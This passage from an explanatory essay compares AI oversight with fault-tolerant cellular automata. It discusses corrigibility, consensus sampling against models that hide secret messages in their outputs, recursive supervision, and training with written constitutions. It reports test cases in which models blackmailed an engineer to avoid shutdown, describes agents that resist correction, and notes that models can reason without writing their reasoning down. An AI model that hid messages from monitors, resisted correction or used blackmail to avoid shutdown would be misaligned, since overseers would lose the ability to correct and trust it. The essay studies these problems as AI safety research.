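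The conditions are easiest to meet when the checker enforces a narrow rule and blocking an action does little harm. For example, a few lines of code could stop a coding agent from deleting a live database during a freeze on changes, provided the agent had no other way to reach the database. The conditions are much harder to meet when the checker has to judge a plan for a city's transit system. Nobody can state in a few lines what makes such a plan good, and rejecting every doubtful plan isn't safe, because the city still needs a transit system.

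## Could AI oversight work with no trusted part?

A checker that has to be perfect can usually do only a narrow job. Toom's and Gács's automata suggest another approach, because they preserve information even though any cell can fail. In a similar oversight system, many overseers would each check a few others and repair any that go wrong. The table lists what the automata have and what the overseers would need instead. Neither Gács nor Christiano makes this comparison.

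| What the automaton has | What the overseers would need |
|---|---|
| Every cell follows the same rule | A shared procedure for checking and repairing one another |
| Nearly all cells start in the right state | A large, sound majority at the start |
| A wrong cell can't resist its neighbours | A way to correct an overseer, whether or not it cooperates |
| Faults rarely hit many chosen cells at once | Errors that are rare and mostly independent |
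| A fault never changes a cell's rule | Retraining that leaves the procedure for checking others intact |

Such a system would preserve whatever standard most of its members began with. Toom's rule treats 0s and 1s alike, so a grid that starts with the wrong bit preserves it as well as it would preserve the right one. Errors that the models share would also limit the system, as they limit any vote.

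### Does a corrigible agent stay corrigible?

Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* gives a reason to hope that AI systems would help with their own repair. In Christiano's broad sense, an agent is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources.

The argument starts with an agent that tries to satisfy its overseer's current preferences. The overseer wants it to stop when someone presses the off button, so it stops. It doesn't need detailed knowledge of human values to work out such preferences, since even a rough model of people predicts that they don't want machines to deceive them. Christiano contrasts this agent with one that has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and cooperates only to promote them. If that copy is slightly wrong, the agent has a reason to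 resist correction.

Most agents would want their successors to share their own preferences, so any error in them would persist or grow. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like the next agent to know them better. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, in which agents that start close enough to what people want move closer, so developers don't have to get everything right at the first attempt.

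A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose that each round of training pushes a model's values 0.1 units further from those of its overseer. Without correction, the error reaches 10 units after 100 rounds. If the model helps its overseer remove half of the existing error before each new push, the error never exceeds 0.2 units. But if the model stops cooperating once the error passes 1 unit, a single push of more than 0.9 units could end the corrections for good.

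Like an eroder, this process keeps removing old errors as new ones arrive. Christiano also uses corrigibility to justify treating agents as either benign or not in reliability amplification. If corrigibility corrects slight drift, the vote only has to handle distinct failures.

But a corrigible agent has to cooperate in its own correction, whereas a wrong cell in Toom's grid does not, because its neighbours determine its next state. An agent that has left the basin of corrigibility has no tendency to return. A corrigible agent also has to recognise its own drift, but training could change something that neither the agent nor its overseer measures. The overseer also remains outside the process as a fixed reference. If AI systems oversaw one another instead, each would move towards the others' preferences, and Christiano's argument doesn't show where they would end up.

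Christiano calls the argument informal and accepts that some small changes could still push an agent out of the basin. Learned corrigibility can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, so it can't be the only protection against failures on those inputs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats designing corrigible goals as an open problem and proposes a way to make any goal corrigible without making the agent less effective when nobody asks it to change.

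### Answers from an unidentified majority

Consensus sampling provides a guarantee even if some of the models are malicious and nobody knows which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir designed it for harms that people can't detect by inspecting a model's output (*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, 2025). For example, a picture that looks ordinary can carry a secret message. But the model that hid the message was much more likely to produce that exact picture than an honest model was, and software can calculate both probabilities.

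Suppose there are k models, of which at least s are safe. The method works as follows:

1. The software picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates how likely each of the k models was to produce that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

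Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three assign an output probabilities of 0.8%, 0.9% and 1%, the software accepts it 94% of the time. If one assigns an output a probability of 20% and the other two each assign it one in a million, the software accepts it about once in 67,000 tries.

The guarantee follows from a simple calculation. In each round, the chance of drawing a particular output is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the s safe models. Adding these chances up over all harmful outputs and R rounds gives a total risk of at most R times the average risk of the safe models. If those models produce something harmful once in a billion times and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100 million, whatever the other models do. Nobody has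 to define "harmful" in advance, because the calculation works for any set of outputs.

How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% when R is 10 and just under 1% when R is 44. But raising R to 44 also raises the limit on the risk to 44 times the safe models' own risk.

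Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains and learns from failed attempts which models are unsafe to use for a task. Kalai's result implies that any method that always answers must have a weaker worst-case guarantee. If safe models hardly overlap, the multiplier on their risk becomes very large, and if they don't overlap at all, it may have no limit.

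Low overlap is a serious practical problem. Two harmless models rarely write the same long text, so their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. The overlap can be much larger for short answers, such as an overseer's decision to approve or reject a proposal. But honest overseers sometimes approve bad proposals by mistake. If they do so 5% of the time and R is 10, the guarantee only caps wrong approvals at 50%. In a talk, Kalai (2025) recommends the method for harms that a sound model would almost never cause, such as deliberate sabotage.

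Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 requests for pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of requests with R at 1 and on none with R at 4. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 requests, the true rate of harmful pictures could also have been as high as 12%.

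The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R+1) bits of a secret, or 2 bits if R is 3. Each card number took up 67 bits, so a malicious model would need at least 34 answers to reveal one, but an overseer may well read that many.

Consensus sampling doesn't require trust in any particular model, but the software must run the procedure correctly and use the models' true probabilities. At least s models must also be safe on the input in question. This is more plausible when the threat is a backdoor planted in one model than when it is a trick that fools nearly all of them. Kalai has no answer for where the safe models would come from.

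The method also doesn't repair bad models, so if retraining spoils one model after another, the safe majority eventually disappears. If a new model is better than the rest, the others may assign its best answers a very low probability, and the software will then reject them. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the one exceptional model could also be the malicious one. As a possible remedy, they suggest that strong models could give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything in its answers. The small model would then become a trusted part.

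### Can sound parts make an unsound whole?

Both Christiano's argument and consensus sampling begin with models that are mostly sound. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a series of objections to Christiano's approach, questioning whether combining such models would produce a sound system. Christiano answered the objections point by point.

Yudkowsky first objected that a group doesn't automatically inherit its members' good intentions. His example was a huge organisation whose members each work for a single day. They arrive knowing arithmetic and could learn some algebra by evening, but together they are supposed to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Yudkowsky argued that if they succeed, they will probably have followed steps that none of them understands. Their good intentions then can't influence how the organisation uses the method, because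 no member knows what it does.

Christiano agreed that sound agents can together carry out a harmful process, but argued that this happens only when some pressure in the system selects for harmful results. Christiano hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. The two disagreed about how far people can break down difficult thinking into small parts, and Christiano wanted to settle this by experiment.

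Christiano has also described how the failure could happen by accident. One member of a group asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks which action would best serve those values. Both questions are reasonable, but the group is now pursuing a fixed description of the user's values and may no longer let the user correct it.

Gács's automaton partly answers Yudkowsky's first objection. None of its cells has an overview of the computation, yet the automaton runs its program reliably. However, it would run a harmful program just as reliably. Fault tolerance keeps the parts' errors from accumulating, but Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if no part ever made an error.

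The second objection was that a system might do more than its developers intended. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have no aims that the person lacks. Yudkowsky doubted that an inexact imitation would be nearly as safe, and thought that an AI capable of an exact one would already be dangerously powerful.

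Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. The plan was to have a more capable overseer examine the model's internal workings, and to search for the situations where the model would behave worst. Christiano called both tasks hard and conceded that the approach would probably fail if either proved impossible.

Yudkowsky also described a form of redundancy that would use a million different AI predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest. The developers would compare the predictions and test them against reality wherever they differed. Christiano had mentioned this possibility but had since become pessimistic about it, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much for a developer with competitors. By that standard, an oversight system with anything like the thousands of copies in Gács and Reif's machine would have far too much overhead.

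### Who supervises the supervisor?

An AI overseer may itself need an overseer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that in one sense no number of further supervisors can solve this problem. The paper models AGI, an AI with general abilities, as a program that can compute anything computable and rewrite itself.

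The proof relies on Rice's theorem of 1953. Take any property of what programs compute, such as being safe, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A system rewrites itself by some rule that turns each program into its successor. Whether a program's safety status survives this step is also a property of what the program computes, so no algorithm can determine it in every case.
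2. A supervisor that examines only a fixed, limited set of inputs can miss changes that affect other inputs. To cover everything the system might do, it has to be as general as the system.
3. If such a supervisor also rewrites itself, the first step applies to it too. No algorithm can determine in every case whether it will go on supervising correctly.
4. A supervisor for the supervisor has the same problem. A finite tower always has an uncertified system at the top, and an infinite tower has no level at which the problem ends.

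Gumbau Mezquita concludes that debate and iterated amplification can't avoid this dilemma, because any supervisor is either weak enough to miss something or too general to be certified.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible system, but developers need one only for the systems they build. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will. The theorem also assumes a rewriting rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe, so it doesn't apply to a system that can adopt only changes proved to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restrictions on rewriting can avoid the result, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

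The theorem also doesn't imply that failure is likely. A system's behavior can be undecidable in the worst case and still be correct with high probability. Gács's automaton, for example, can run any program, so no algorithm can determine in general what it will eventually compute. Gács could still prove that each cell is very probably right at any given time, because the proof concerns how faithfully the cells carry out the program, whatever it is. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question.

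For the same reason, the paper's argument against statistical testing is weaker than it looks. The paper describes a system that passes every test at each stage but fails on the next input. Such a system is possible because the tests are fixed in advance and the system is built around them. If testers draw inputs at random and keep them secret, a system that fails on 1% of inputs has a 1% chance of passing 459 tests. Random tests can still miss very rare failures, or failures that begin only when the system meets a new kind of input.

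To stay reliable forever, the system would also need its risk of disaster to shrink over time. If each round of oversight carries a 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 200 rounds is 63%. If the risk starts at 0.5% and halves every round, the total risk stays below 1%. Gács's proof depends on failure probabilities that shrink similarly from one level to the next. Computability theory doesn't rule out shrinking the risk this way in AI oversight. Gács could calculate his probabilities from an assumption about noise, but nobody can yet calculate how likely a round of training is to produce a dangerous model.

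### When training changes the rule

The biggest difference between Gács's automata and AI systems is what a fault can change. In the automata, a fault can change a cell's state but never its rule. A language model has no such separation, because the same weights determine both how it answers and how it judges other models. Retraining meant to improve its answers can therefore also change how it oversees other models.

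Such a change resembles a permanent fault, which Toom's rule can't withstand. It could be even worse, because a stuck cell only gives its neighbours a wrong value, while an altered overseer might help train other models and pass on the alteration. Suppose each altered overseer alters 0.8 others on average before someone replaces it. An outbreak that starts with one overseer then affects about five in total and dies out. If the average is 1.2, the outbreak can keep growing until it reaches much of the system.

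Software has one advantage over physical cells, because a developer can restore an exact copy of a model's weights if an accident damages them. This doesn't help when the weights change through training meant to improve the model, because the old weights are then no longer the right ones to restore.

The quantum automaton of Dünnweber and colleagues may be a closer analogy for AI oversight than Gács's, because it repairs its stored program along with its data, while its underlying operation never changes. An oversight system could likewise treat its AI models as repairable data and keep unchanged only the procedure for checking and replacing them. It wouldn't depend on any one model being trustworthy, but it would depend on the trustworthiness of the software that replaces models and the people who can alter that software.

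AI systems can already do some of the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain other models that showed problems such as deception. The agents searched the literature, devised training methods and tested them on the target model. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

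However, the agents depended on public benchmarks, a fixed reference they hadn't created, to determine which repairs had worked. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The improvements would need to last in recursive oversight, because every round retrains the models.

### How well does a written standard govern a model?

A written standard could be the fixed reference when the old weights no longer can. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It explains how Claude should behave and why. For the current stage of AI development, it generally gives not undermining appropriate human oversight priority over other aims. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the constitution is about 20,000 words long and has a direct role in training.

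People can store a constitution exactly and check every copy. But a cell's transition function directly determines what the cell does, whereas a constitution affects a model only through training, so its influence on the model can change while the text stays the same.

A written standard has some influence on a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a written standard, then trained them further in how to behave. Two models with identical further training could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different standards.

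*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far such training carries over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

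They got the same improvement from a much smaller and quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model trained on this set also did better than models trained on temptations in a broader assessment of behaviour. Claude had revised each answer in the set to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

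In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such gains lasted through a later stage of training by trial and error. That stage was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it doesn't show whether the gains would survive training that encouraged different behavior.

These results are encouraging because they show that a written standard can affect behaviour in situations it doesn't mention. But a 19% rate of blackmail is still very high, even in a test designed to provoke it. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. And because Claude revised the training examples, its reading of the constitution shaped what the next model learned. If an earlier model misread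 the constitution, a later one could learn the same mistake even if the text hadn't changed.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which used older models and found that some methods generalised much better than others. But it means nobody can assume a newly trained overseer will apply the standard wherever it is needed.

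Other overseers would then have to notice when it doesn't, and this may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A cell in Toom's grid can read its neighbours' states directly, but an overseer that sees only another model's answers may not find out that the model's rule has changed until the model acts on the change. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity.
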